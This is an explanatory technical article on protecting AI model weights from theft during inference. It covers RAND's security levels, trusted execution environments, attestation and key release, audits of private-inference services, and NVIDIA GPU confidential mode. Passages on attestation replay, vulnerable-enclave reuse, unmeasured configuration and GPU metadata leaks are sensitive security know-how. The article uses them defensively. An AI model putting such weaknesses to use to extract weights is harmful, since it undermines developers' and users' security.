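# Protecting AI Model Weights When Serving on Mixed Data-Centre Hardware

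## What has to be protected when a model is served, and from whom?

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, which can fill terabytes of storage. Serving a model, or inference, means keeping its weights loaded on machines in a data centre and using them to compute an answer to each request. Most of the arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are chips built mainly for this work, such as NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium.

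Model weights are worth stealing because they hold the result of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense, and running the model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one) by RAND's estimate. The thief also needs the architecture, which is the layout of the network's layers, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The developer's restrictions and monitoring do not apply to a stolen copy, and the developer cannot cancel the copy as it would a stolen password.

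### The path of the weights

An AI server consists of a host and the accelerators attached to it. The host is an ordinary computer with its own processors, memory and operating system. A common design has two processors and eight GPUs. In a cloud, the host usually also runs a hypervisor, software that divides one machine into several virtual machines and can normally read the memory of all of them. For example, an administrator who saves a snapshot of a running virtual machine gets a copy of its memory.

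On a server without special protection, the weights begin as an encrypted file in cloud storage. Because the file is useless without its key, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer Anthropic, accepts weaker protection for the stored file than for the serving machine. The host fetches the file, obtains the key and decrypts the weights. They are then unencrypted in the host's memory, on the link to the accelerator (usually PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-in cards), and finally in the accelerator's memory, where they stay as long as the model is in service. A frontier model is too large for one accelerator, so operators spread it over several. The links between these accelerators carry intermediate results and sometimes, while a model is loading, pieces of the weights.

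Weights protected by ordinary encryption must be decrypted before the model can compute with them. Each layer multiplies incoming numbers by weights and adds up the products. With weights 2 and 3 and inputs 5 and 1, the sum is 13. Ordinary encryption replaces the 2 and the 3 with random-looking values, and doing the same calculation with those values gives a meaningless result.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted values without decrypting them, and the result is correct once someone decrypts it. It is slow because an encrypted value is far larger than the number it hides, multiplying two of them takes a great many ordinary operations, and a large model performs many billions of multiplications for every token. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that the technique was not mature enough for the scale and performance that inference needs. In *SL5 Standard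 for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (March 2026) still assume that sensitive data must exist unencrypted during computation. An unencrypted copy therefore has to exist somewhere, and the designer chooses where to put it and who can read memory there.

### Three parties and their secrets

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties. The model owner is usually the company that trained the model. The user (their term is "data owner") sends prompts and receives answers. The service provider runs the machines. It either rents them out as bare infrastructure or sells inference as a managed service, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Google with Vertex AI.

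The model owner wants to hide the weights and architecture from the user and the cloud provider. The user wants to hide prompts and answers from the owner and the provider. The provider wants to host the service and be able to assure both that it cannot read their secrets. A system can protect either the weights or the user's data without protecting the other. For example, a server might hide the weights perfectly from the provider while the model owner logs every prompt.

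The roles can also overlap. A developer that serves from its own data centre is both owner and provider, so the remaining threats are intruders and its own staff. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the owner might have no direct access to the weights, from the first stage of training onward.

More often the owner and the provider are different companies whose interests partly conflict. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, which covers the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and that they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. This matters even if the provider is honest. A break-in at the provider or one corrupt employee there could give an attacker control of everything outside the protected part of the machine, which is the level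 of control that the usual threat model in this field assumes.

### The basic terms

The "protected part of the machine" is a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the host operating system and hypervisor. Other software cannot read its memory, and debugging tools do not work on it. One example is a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor with the SEV-SNP feature. If the provider's administrator takes a snapshot of its memory, the snapshot contains only encrypted data. Confidential computing is the processing of data inside such environments.

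Attestation is a signed statement of what software a machine has loaded, in a form that another party can check. The statement contains measurements, which are cryptographic hashes: short fingerprints of the software that change if a single byte of it changes. A model owner's key server, the service that holds the decryption key for the weights, might compare the fingerprint of the loading program with the approved one and release the key only if they match. (The word has looser uses too. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page of practical guidance, applies it to assurances about a model's performance or fairness, which is a different matter.)

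The root of trust is the hardware component and key that an attestation ultimately depends on, for instance a secret key that the manufacturer writes into the chip's fuses during production. An attacker who extracted that key could sign a valid attestation for a machine with no protection.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must behave as intended for the weights to stay secret. The processor, its firmware and the program that decrypts the weights clearly belong to it. People can belong to it too, as in an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic. A model owner keeps its encrypted weights in Amazon's storage and the key in Amazon's key service, under a rule that only the TEE may use the key. An attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the rule to gain access to the key and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE, so anyone who can use that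 account is part of the TCB.

The location of the TEE determines where the weights are unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several arrangements, compared below with an unprotected server.

| Place | No TEE | TEE on the host only | TEEs on host and accelerator | TEE on the accelerator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | encrypted | encrypted | encrypted | encrypted |
| Host memory | plain | plain inside the TEE | plain inside the TEE | encrypted |
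| Link to the accelerator | plain | plain | encrypted | encrypted |
| Accelerator memory | plain | plain | plain, closed to the host | plain, closed to the host |

With a TEE on the accelerator only, the host passes along data that it cannot decrypt, so its software does not have to be trusted to keep the weights secret. A TEE on the host only is the weakest of the protected arrangements. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that it is "not airtight", because the weights cross the link to the accelerator unencrypted, and they would call it secure only with further hardware protection on the accelerator. The chip determines which of these arrangements an operator can use.

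### How strong an attacker?

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level (SL) for defending against each. It drew on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government to define the levels.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateur attempts | hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
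| SL2 | professional but opportunistic attacks | individual professional hackers; capable groups with no particular interest in this target |
| SL3 | attacks by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can run over 100 such operations a year |
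| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | the few operations to which the strongest states give priority |

RAND first includes confidential computing at SL4, "when available", and sets conditions for its use. The TEE must withstand physical attack, which RAND says the GPUs of 2024 could not do. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and never leave it. The TEE may run only signed code that has been audited in advance, and that code may output only the model's response.

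RAND gives two options for SL5. One is a completely isolated network from which no more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month, which is hard to combine with a public service. The other is a new device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box in which banks and certificate authorities use keys without ever taking them out. The weights themselves, not just their keys, would exist only inside the device's TEE. Its hardware would allow inference and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) but have no way to output the weights. RAND recommended developing such devices and said that nobody could reach SL5 at the time.

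These upper levels rest on expert judgement, and there is little public record of attacks to test them against. RAND reports that experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. But they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is the next step for protecting weights.

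RAND does not appear to have revised the five levels since. Its June 2024 revision corrected formatting, added acknowledgements and extended an appendix. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to the know-how behind a model and sets out a parallel scale for protecting it.

The more substantial development comes from outside RAND, in a draft that Thiergart and colleagues wrote for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group with participants from AI companies, data-centre operators and government. They describe an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. An accelerator would need protections including its own root of trust, the ability to block the host's access to its memory without the host's help, encrypted links to other accelerators and resistance to tampering,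 but they find that commercial chips still fall short. Their SL5 network has no outside connection or publicly accessible parts, because it is meant mainly for a company using its models internally to automate AI research. The design therefore does not cover a fleet that serves the public, for which RAND's SL4 conditions remain the more useful yardstick.

Companies do not publish which level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

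### Why the same model runs on different chips

The leading developers use more than one kind of accelerator, which makes model weights harder to protect than if they used a single well-protected one. In October 2025 Anthropic said its strategy relied on three chip platforms: Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and NVIDIA's GPUs. In April 2026 it confirmed that it trains and runs Claude on all three. It added AMD as a fourth supplier in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

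OpenAI is also moving toward mixed hardware. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the newsletter writer elsiejang1, notes that in October 2025 the company announced deals with AMD and with Broadcom, which designs custom chips, to supplement its NVIDIA fleet from 2026. These deals show what OpenAI plans to use, so they are weaker evidence than Anthropic's statement about what it already does.

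Anthropic says it uses several kinds of chip so that it can match each workload to the chip that suits it best and give customers a more resilient service. Limited supply is plainly another reason, because a company short of capacity takes the chips it can get. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how Anthropic scrambled for capacity from SpaceX, Google and others after demand for its products took it by surprise.

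The role of cost is more of an inference, but an easy one. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, its largest expense and more than half its revenue for the period. At that scale, even a small percentage saving from moving a workload to a cheaper chip justifies a lot of engineering work. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving accounts for less than a third of this spending, and research and development for most of the rest.

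The operators vary as well as the chips. By November 2025 Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three largest cloud companies. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic now plans data centres of its own. The result is a mixed fleet, in which servers with different accelerators, processors, firmware and operators all serve the same model.

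Every platform in such a fleet holds a usable copy of the model's weights. Engineers rearrange the weights for each chip and often round them to fewer digits, but a thief can convert one format into another, and RAND notes that models still perform decently with only four bits per weight. An attacker can therefore target the least protected platform. RAND lists less secure extra copies among its 38 ways of stealing weights, and warns that one such copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. Strong isolation on the GPUs does not protect a copy on another company's accelerator if the host can read that accelerator's memory.

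## How does a server prove itself before it receives the key to the weights?

In the simplest case, all servers in a data centre have the same hardware and run the same software. A server that has just restarted can fetch the encrypted weights from storage, but it has no key, and the key server has to decide whether to send one. A password saved on the machine would not be sufficient proof, because anyone who controls the host could copy it and use it elsewhere. The key server needs evidence of what software runs inside the TEE, and that evidence has to come from hardware that the host's administrator cannot alter.

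### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages, with firmware starting the operating system, which then starts the applications. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and adds the hash to a register, a small store in protected hardware. On an ordinary server, the register is in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor can maintain the register.

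Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. Osborn and Challener (2013), of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, explain that it can only send the TPM a hash with which to extend the register. The chip joins this hash to the old value and hashes the two together:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means writing one value after the other.

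In a toy version, suppose measurements have two digits and H joins two numbers into a four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 00.

| Stage | Approved software: measurement | Register | Altered operating system: measurement | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 23 | 0023 → 23 | 23 | 0023 → 23 |
| Operating system | 58 | 2358 → 30 | 14 | 2314 → 83 |
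| Program that loads the weights | 71 | 3071 → 64 | 71 | 8371 → 29 |

The approved software produces a final value of 64 and the altered version produces 29, although both use the same loading program. The order of measurement also matters, since measuring the loading program before the operating system would give 90. The altered operating system could supply a false hash for the program that follows it, but the firmware has already added the operating system's own hash, and nothing can remove that hash.

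Because there are only 97 possible results, an attacker could soon find a false hash that brings the register back to 64. Intel's confidential virtual machines and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves use SHA-384, a hash function with about 10^115 possible results, which makes that search infeasible.

A real boot has many more steps. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, documentation from an open-source networking project, lists 136 measured events for one Intel machine running Ubuntu Linux. Nobody can work out the events from the final value, so the machine also logs them. A verifier repeats the calculation from the log and checks that the result matches the value in the register.

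Manufacturers divide the measurements differently. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a virtual machine under Intel's TDX has one register for its initial contents and four that software can extend while the machine runs. *Attestation Report*, a guide from the vendor enclaive, gives the virtual machine's firmware as an example of what the first register covers. A Nitro Enclave, an isolated virtual machine on Amazon's servers, has six measurements, including a hash of the whole image file it starts from.

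Measured boot records the software a machine loads, so another party can check the record and refuse to trust the machine. It does not stop altered software from running. No earlier stage measures the first code in the chain, so everyone has to trust that code along with the hardware.

### The challenge and the reply

The host carries every message between the TEE and the key server, so an attacker on the host can read, change and record them. The exchange has to work anyway. A typical version goes like this:

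1. The key server sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The program in the TEE generates a one-time pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key stays in the TEE's memory.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurements, the random number and the public key.
4. The key server checks the signature against certificates from the hardware's manufacturer or the cloud provider. It checks that the random number is the one it just sent, and it compares the measurements with reference values, meaning values that the model owner approved in advance.
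5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the key to the weights with the public key from the report and sends back the result.

Only the program in the TEE can decrypt this reply. (If the accelerator issues its own attestation, the key server should check that too.)

Putting the public key inside the report prevents interception. If the key were sent separately, an attacker could forward a genuine report with their own public key and read the reply. *How Amazon Nitro Enclaves uses Amazon KMS*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes the same safeguard. AWS's key management service (KMS) relies on the report's signature as proof that the public key came from a valid enclave, AWS's word for its TEE.

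The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. Replay gains an attacker little without the TEE's private key, which is needed to use the reply, but it becomes dangerous once the attacker has broken into a TEE and copied its private keys. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes this weakness in a system that Meta built to run AI features on private WhatsApp messages. Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found that its reports contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the user's device. An attacker who had compromised a single TEE could have set up a false server anywhere and presented the old report indefinitely. Meta now includes a random value from each connection. AWS explains that the random number is optional in Nitro Enclaves, so the designer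 of a service has to remember to request it. The certificate in the report expires after three hours, which leaves a long time for a replay.

Whoever checks the report must also know which parts of it to trust. The audit found that WhatsApp's software accepted the version number that the firmware reported for itself. Researchers have extracted encryption keys from older versions of AMD's firmware, so an attacker who controlled old firmware could have passed it off as new. AMD also signs the version into a certificate that the firmware cannot forge, and after the audit Meta checked the version in that certificate instead.

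### Two keys for one set of weights

Systems of this kind usually add another layer, called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, the key encryption key, encrypts the data key and stays in the key server. The encrypted data key is unreadable without the key encryption key, so it can be stored beside the weights in ordinary cloud storage, as AWS recommends to its customers. When a server starts, it sends the encrypted data key with its report. The key server decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the one-time public key and returns it.

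Only a few dozen bytes have to pass through the key server this way, whereas the weights may fill terabytes. The owner can also replace the key encryption key without re-encrypting the weights. A good key server never reveals its keys and offers only a few operations, such as decryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker therefore needs permission to use the key instead of a copy of it.

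Protecting too many copies of a model with the same key is risky, because one compromised key would expose all of them. A cipher can also safely encrypt only a limited amount of data under one key, and model weights come closer to that limit than most files because they are so large. Encrypted weights are still worth stealing, since a thief can keep a copy for years and decrypt it if someone breaks into the key server.

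### Where the key server runs

The most convenient place to check a server's attestation report is the cloud provider's own key service, in the model owner's account. AWS's service can do this without extra software. AWS's *Amazon KMS condition keys for Amazon Nitro Enclaves* gives a sample policy under which one named role may decrypt data only if the image hash in the report equals the hash in the policy. This policy stops an attacker who has stolen the encrypted file. It also stops one who controls the host and starts a modified program there, because that program's hash will not match.

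An attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can still edit the policy, as in the earlier example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic. A bribed administrator could do the same, and the provider could bypass the policy because it runs the key service.

A model owner can instead run a key server on its own machine, outside that cloud. A compromised cloud account then doesn't give access to the policy, and the provider has no key to use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this eliminates the risk of policy edits. That seems too strong, because an intruder on the owner's machine could change the policy there. Key traffic also crosses an outside network, and the owner has to build a secure key server and write the attestation checks, which *Cryptographic attestation* from AWS tells customers to do if they use an outside service.

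Such checks are easy to get wrong. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public dashboard run by Andrew Miller, tests commercial AI services that claim to use TEEs. A May 2026 copy noted that verification software from Phala, a company that operates TEEs for such services, read NVIDIA's and Intel's attestation tokens without verifying their signatures. A key server with the same fault would accept forged tokens. Phala's *dstack security update attestation pipeline hardening* describes fixes to the company's attestation software, including making some checks mandatory that were previously left to each user's policy.

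The third option is to put the key server inside the TEE that runs the model. The key originates there and never leaves, as RAND requires for SL4. No administrator can edit the rules from outside, and no key traffic crosses an external network. But a flaw in the TEE or its software could expose the key encryption key as well as the weights. Some current enclaves also have no permanent storage, so they lose the key when they shut down. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest an enclave that stays on and holds the key in its encrypted memory. If it fails, the owner needs another copy of the weights to encrypt again, and the design was partly meant to avoid such copies.

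As a precaution in any of these arrangements, the owner can log each use of the key. For especially dangerous models, it can also keep the key server offline until a machine needs to start. This is fairly practical because a server needs the key only while it loads the weights and may then run for a long time.

### Connecting a hash to source code

A reference value is a hash of an approved binary (the file of machine instructions). A match shows that a machine has loaded the same binary, but not what the binary does. People review source code, which a compiler then turns into the binary that the hardware measures. Someone who controls the build machine can add instructions that send the weights to an outside address, and the owner may approve the resulting hash without noticing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk by Aumasson and Merino, who showed that tools for building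 Intel enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

Reproducible builds are the strongest remedy. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. The model owner and the cloud provider can each build the program separately and compare hashes. An attacker would then have to corrupt both build machines in the same way, or a tool that both use. Reproducibility is hard to achieve because ordinary builds pick up accidental differences, such as the time of compilation or the order of files. The container image (the program packaged with the libraries it needs) and the final enclave image must be reproducible too.

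Trail of Bits reports that Meta had made progress on reproducible builds for WhatsApp but still found full reproducibility hard. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide to Phala's software framework dstack, calls reproducible builds ideal but often impractical for complex applications. It suggests building the program inside a TEE instead, so that attestation can cover the build. Verifiers must then trust the build environment and everything the build reads.

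If a build is not reproducible, specialists can use tools such as BinDiff to compare the binary with the source code. This is slower and less certain than checking a reproducible build, because a person has to decide whether each unexplained difference is harmless, and a skilled attacker will try to make a harmful difference look ordinary.

If verifiers accept only binaries whose hashes appear in a public log of approved hashes, an operator who approves a special version for one victim leaves a public record of it. NEAR AI, another company that runs models in TEEs, records changes to its approved configurations on a public blockchain, according to Miller's dashboard. Such a log does not make the code safe, and outsiders can properly examine an entry only if they can connect its hash to source code.

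A model owner needs less of this evidence if it writes and builds its own loading program, because it already knows which program the hash identifies, provided its build machine can be trusted. It still has reason to want a second build and a log, since without them one employee might add a hash to the approved list. Users and cloud providers did not build the program, so they must rely on published evidence.

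### What attestation does not prove

A valid report proves which software a genuine machine loaded, provided nobody has extracted the signing key from the hardware. That software may still have flaws. Trail of Bits' *2025 Year in Review* describes vulnerabilities the company disclosed in October 2025 in confidential computing systems that used LUKS2, a common disk encryption format. An attacker with access to the storage disks could use them to extract confidential data. An approved image containing such a flaw would still pass attestation.

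Suppose an owner finds a flaw in a program, releases a repaired version and adds its hash to the key policy, but forgets to remove the old hash. An attacker who controls the host can start the old program, obtain the key with a valid report, and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "bring your own vulnerable enclave".

Unmeasured settings are another gap, as two cases in the WhatsApp audit show. In the first, the system read a configuration file after taking its measurements. An insider at Meta could have used a setting in that file to make the approved program load a malicious library at start-up without invalidating the attestation. The second involved ACPI tables, which the host uses to describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have listed a fake device with permission to read and write arbitrary memory, including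 memory that should have been closed to the host. Meta restricted the configuration file's contents and made the start-up software verify the tables.

The audit found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16, partly resolved four, and left eight minor ones open. Trail of Bits attributes the problems to the implementation and thinks the basic idea of a TEE is sound. But a large company with capable engineers made these errors, and Trail of Bits expects other teams to repeat them.

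The measurement sometimes leaves out the program that will use the key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how the company encountered this problem while building a way to license secret model weights to customers. Its TEE covers a whole server running many containers. The hardware measures the server's system software at launch, before the containers start, so two servers with the same system software produce the same measurements even if their containers differ. A policy based on those measurements alone would have let any container on such a server fetch any other container's secrets, so the company had to establish each container's identity separately.

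Another limit is that the hash describes a program only as it was when loaded. If an attacker later exploits a flaw to take over the running program, the register still holds the original hash, so the machine will answer a new challenge with a valid report. Restarting the machine from the approved image removes an attacker whose code exists only in memory, but the key server cannot take back a key or weights that the attacker has already copied.

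### An outside check of a commercial service

Venice, an AI service, offers private inference as one of its tiers. The models are open-weight, so the secrets to protect are the users' prompts. The protections are nearly the same as for secret weights, and outsiders can test them. NEAR AI (2026), one of Venice's suppliers, announced in March that users could choose models where "nobody, including the infrastructure provider, can see the data at all."

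*Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) examines a route through a different supplier, Phala. The user's software encrypts a prompt with a public key from an Intel TDX report. A gateway inside a Phala TEE decrypts the prompt, checks the attestation of the next machine, and forwards the prompt to it over a connection tied to that machine's key. The second machine then sends the prompt to a server with GPUs. Bednar verified the reports himself as far as the second machine and concluded that Venice cannot read the prompts.

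He was less confident about Phala. The gateway's start-up script can install a key that gives its holder remote administrator access over SSH. An encrypted setting determines whether the key is installed, so the attestation can't show whether anyone has this access. Anyone who does can enter the TEE and read every prompt. The gateway also compiles its code at start-up using an unmeasured cache of earlier results, so the attestation report identifies the source code but not the exact binary. A post from the same month, under the name Juraj (2026), adds that if the next machine fails its check, the gateway records the failure and sends the prompt anyway. The serving software on the last machine is unmeasured and could write prompts to a log.

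Phala's *Private Inference* stresses that the connections end inside attested machines and that each response comes with a signed receipt. Even if both are true, they don't answer Bednar's objections, which concern what happens inside those machines. zkSecurity's *phala dstack* covers an earlier audit, a 2025 review of the framework under the gateway, and Phala promptly addressed its findings. That audit doesn't settle the objections either, because several of the gaps Bednar found come from how Phala configured the gateway.

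Miller's dashboard partly confirms Bednar's results, which is useful because Bednar also writes software for connecting to Venice and used an AI model to check his work. In May 2026 it showed that Phala-hosted models sold through another service, RedPill, all started from development images, versions meant for testing, with SSH switched on and a script that installs the operator's key. This was the same operator and the same type of fault on different machines. Bednar is still the only source for the finding about Venice's own gateway. Of the 22 entries in the dashboard's table, one, a Venice model, passed every required check, and several others did not respond. According to the page, even a pass does not establish that inference is private.

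A model owner has an advantage over Venice's users because the owner decides when to release the key. A development image has a different hash from a production image, so a key server with strict reference values would reject the development image before any secret reached the machine. However, the key server could not detect whether somebody had used the encrypted setting to install an SSH key, so the owner would have to reject any image whose start-up script accepts one.

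## How do NVIDIA GPUs protect weights, and what does it cost?

Once the key server has released the key, a program in a confidential virtual machine on the host can decrypt the weights. The weights still have to reach the GPU, and on an ordinary server the host can read both the link to the GPU and the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode is meant to stop the host from reading either. NVIDIA introduced it with the Hopper generation of data-centre GPUs (the H100 and H200) and continued it in Blackwell (the B200 and B300). The mode needs a host processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, so it is an example of the arrangement with TEEs on both host and accelerator.

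### From power-on to loaded weights

NVIDIA documents the mode only in outline. The fullest public account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), in which researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the system from the outside on an H100.

The operator switches the mode on, and it takes effect when the GPU next resets. The GPU contains several small processors, which start one after another and run only firmware signed by NVIDIA. This is called secure boot and, unlike measured boot, it stops altered software from running. The driver in the virtual machine supplies some of the firmware, leaving it in host memory that an attacker could change. The GPU therefore copies that firmware into its own memory and checks the signature there before running it.

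The driver and the GPU then agree on a shared secret through a standard protocol, SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). They use this secret to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100. Most of the keys belong to the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from accessing the protected region, which makes up nearly all of the GPU's memory, and most of the control registers.

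The driver still accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as ready, normally after checking its attestation. The root of trust is a unique key in each GPU's fuses. At start-up the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which signs the attestation report. A verifier follows a chain of certificates from the second key to NVIDIA's root certificate and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. It uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. Finally, it compares the measurements in the report with reference values, which come from NVIDIA because the model owner cannot inspect or build the GPU's firmware.

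According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), a GPU in developer mode starts out marked as ready. A loading program that skips the attestation check could therefore send weights to it, even though the GPU would fail that check.

The virtual machine can now send the weights to the GPU, but neither can read the other's memory. The host processor keeps all devices out of the virtual machine's private memory, and the GPU's firewall keeps the host out of the protected region. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the company's white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes passing the weights through a staging buffer (NVIDIA says "bounce buffer") in ordinary host memory that anyone on the host can read. Software in the virtual machine encrypts a block of weights with a session key and writes it to the buffer. The GPU fetches the block, checks that nobody has altered it, and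 decrypts it into the protected region. Each message also uses a new counter value, so an old block fails the check if an attacker sends it again.

An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can still take the unencrypted weights before they reach the GPU. Gu and colleagues add that the virtual machine has full rights to configure the GPU, so a break-in also undermines the GPU's protection.

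NVIDIA also switches off features that could leak data. Profilers, which engineers use to see what a GPU is doing, can no longer trace its work. The usual timers for GPU operations become unreliable, because precise timings can reveal something about the data. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, call this a deliberate restriction, but NVIDIA's 2025 release notes say the timers might return in a later release. NVIDIA blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card too.

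### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

NVIDIA's GPU generations differ mainly in how many GPUs can work together and how data is protected on the links between them. NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Vera Rubin NVL72, from the generation after Blackwell, connects a whole rack of GPUs.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the host | encrypted, through a staging buffer | encrypted, through a staging buffer | protected, according to NVIDIA |
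| GPU memory | unencrypted, but closed to the host | closed to the host; sources conflict on encryption | protected, according to NVIDIA |
| NVLink between GPUs | unencrypted | encrypted | protected, according to NVIDIA |
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs (1 in the original mode) | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs and 36 processors |

A frontier model can use the mode only if the group of GPUs has enough memory to hold its weights. A model with 397 billion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 397 gigabytes. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the model needs at least three of them.

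Hopper's original confidential mode allowed one GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode that gives one virtual machine eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. It also extended attestation to the switches. Protected PCIe encrypts traffic to the host but, to improve performance, not traffic between the GPUs. A thief would need physical access to the server to intercept that unencrypted traffic.

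Blackwell lagged behind Hopper for a while in the number of GPUs a virtual machine could use. In August 2025 NVIDIA still limited each virtual machine to one B200, and described the limit as temporary in its release notes. A later post on NVIDIA's developer blog gives the maximum as eight, with NVLink encryption. Asad and Grunseid have run models on eight B200s in this configuration.

For Vera Rubin, the only description is NVIDIA's own. *Confidential AI Solutions*, a product page, advertises a single security domain that spans 72 GPUs, 36 processors and their interconnects. It says the domain protects memory, which is a weaker claim than saying the domain encrypts it.

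That distinction is already causing confusion about Blackwell. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted and that Blackwell's B100 encrypts its memory, though they had no B100 to test. Asad and Grunseid likewise describe weights as encrypted in a B200's memory. But their list of the boundaries that the mode encrypts omits GPU memory, and they did not set out to test security.

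NVIDIA's release notes, however, suggest that the B200 does not encrypt its memory. They state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with external memory chips, encrypts the traffic between the GPU and those chips. They make no such statement about the B200, whose memory is inside the same package as the GPU. Performance is further, weak evidence, since Chrapek and colleagues expected memory encryption to slow Blackwell noticeably, but Asad and Grunseid found no slowdown in memory. The B200 probably relies on its firewall and sealed package instead of encryption. NVIDIA's documents don't settle whether the B200's memory is encrypted, so a model owner should plan as if it is not.

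A newer standard called TDISP is due to change the host link. It lets a GPU that has passed attestation read the virtual machine's private memory directly, while hardware encrypts the link. This removes the staging buffer, so software no longer needs to encrypt every transfer. The processor and the GPU must both support TDISP, and any switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through. According to Gu and colleagues, both Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers as of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, and Linux received its first support for the new link encryption in February 2026.

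Session keys are another weak point in the 2025 release. They too can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data, but NVIDIA did not yet support replacing them on Blackwell or in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. NVIDIA warns in its release notes that an attacker who controls a Hopper server could collect encrypted traffic and try to break it. Operators can get new keys by shutting down the virtual machine and starting it again, but they must then reload the weights.

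### What outsiders could check

Gu and colleagues could inspect only part of the system. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel drivers, so they added code to record the messages between the driver and the GPU. They also intercepted calls from NVIDIA's closed-source software to an encryption library, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They could not inspect the firmware inside the GPU or most of CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU. Even some basic facts remained uncertain. For example, an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents differ on which processor on the chip handles attestation.

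They tested the firewall by acting as an attacker on the host. Their program read through the GPU's 16-megabyte window of control registers, four bytes at a time. With the confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned data. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned error codes, and 1,042 locations (0.02%) still returned data. NVIDIA has not published what most of the registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether an attacker could learn anything useful from those 1,042.

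The researchers then examined six paths by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. The path for control commands had the clearest leak. The driver encrypts the commands but not their metadata, such as sequence numbers and queue positions. An attacker can find this metadata by scanning the host's memory for the table that leads to it, which is recognisable because it begins with its own address. The attacker could then follow the driver's activity and guess the type of some commands. Changing the queue positions might also make the GPU skip commands, repeat them or run them in the wrong order.

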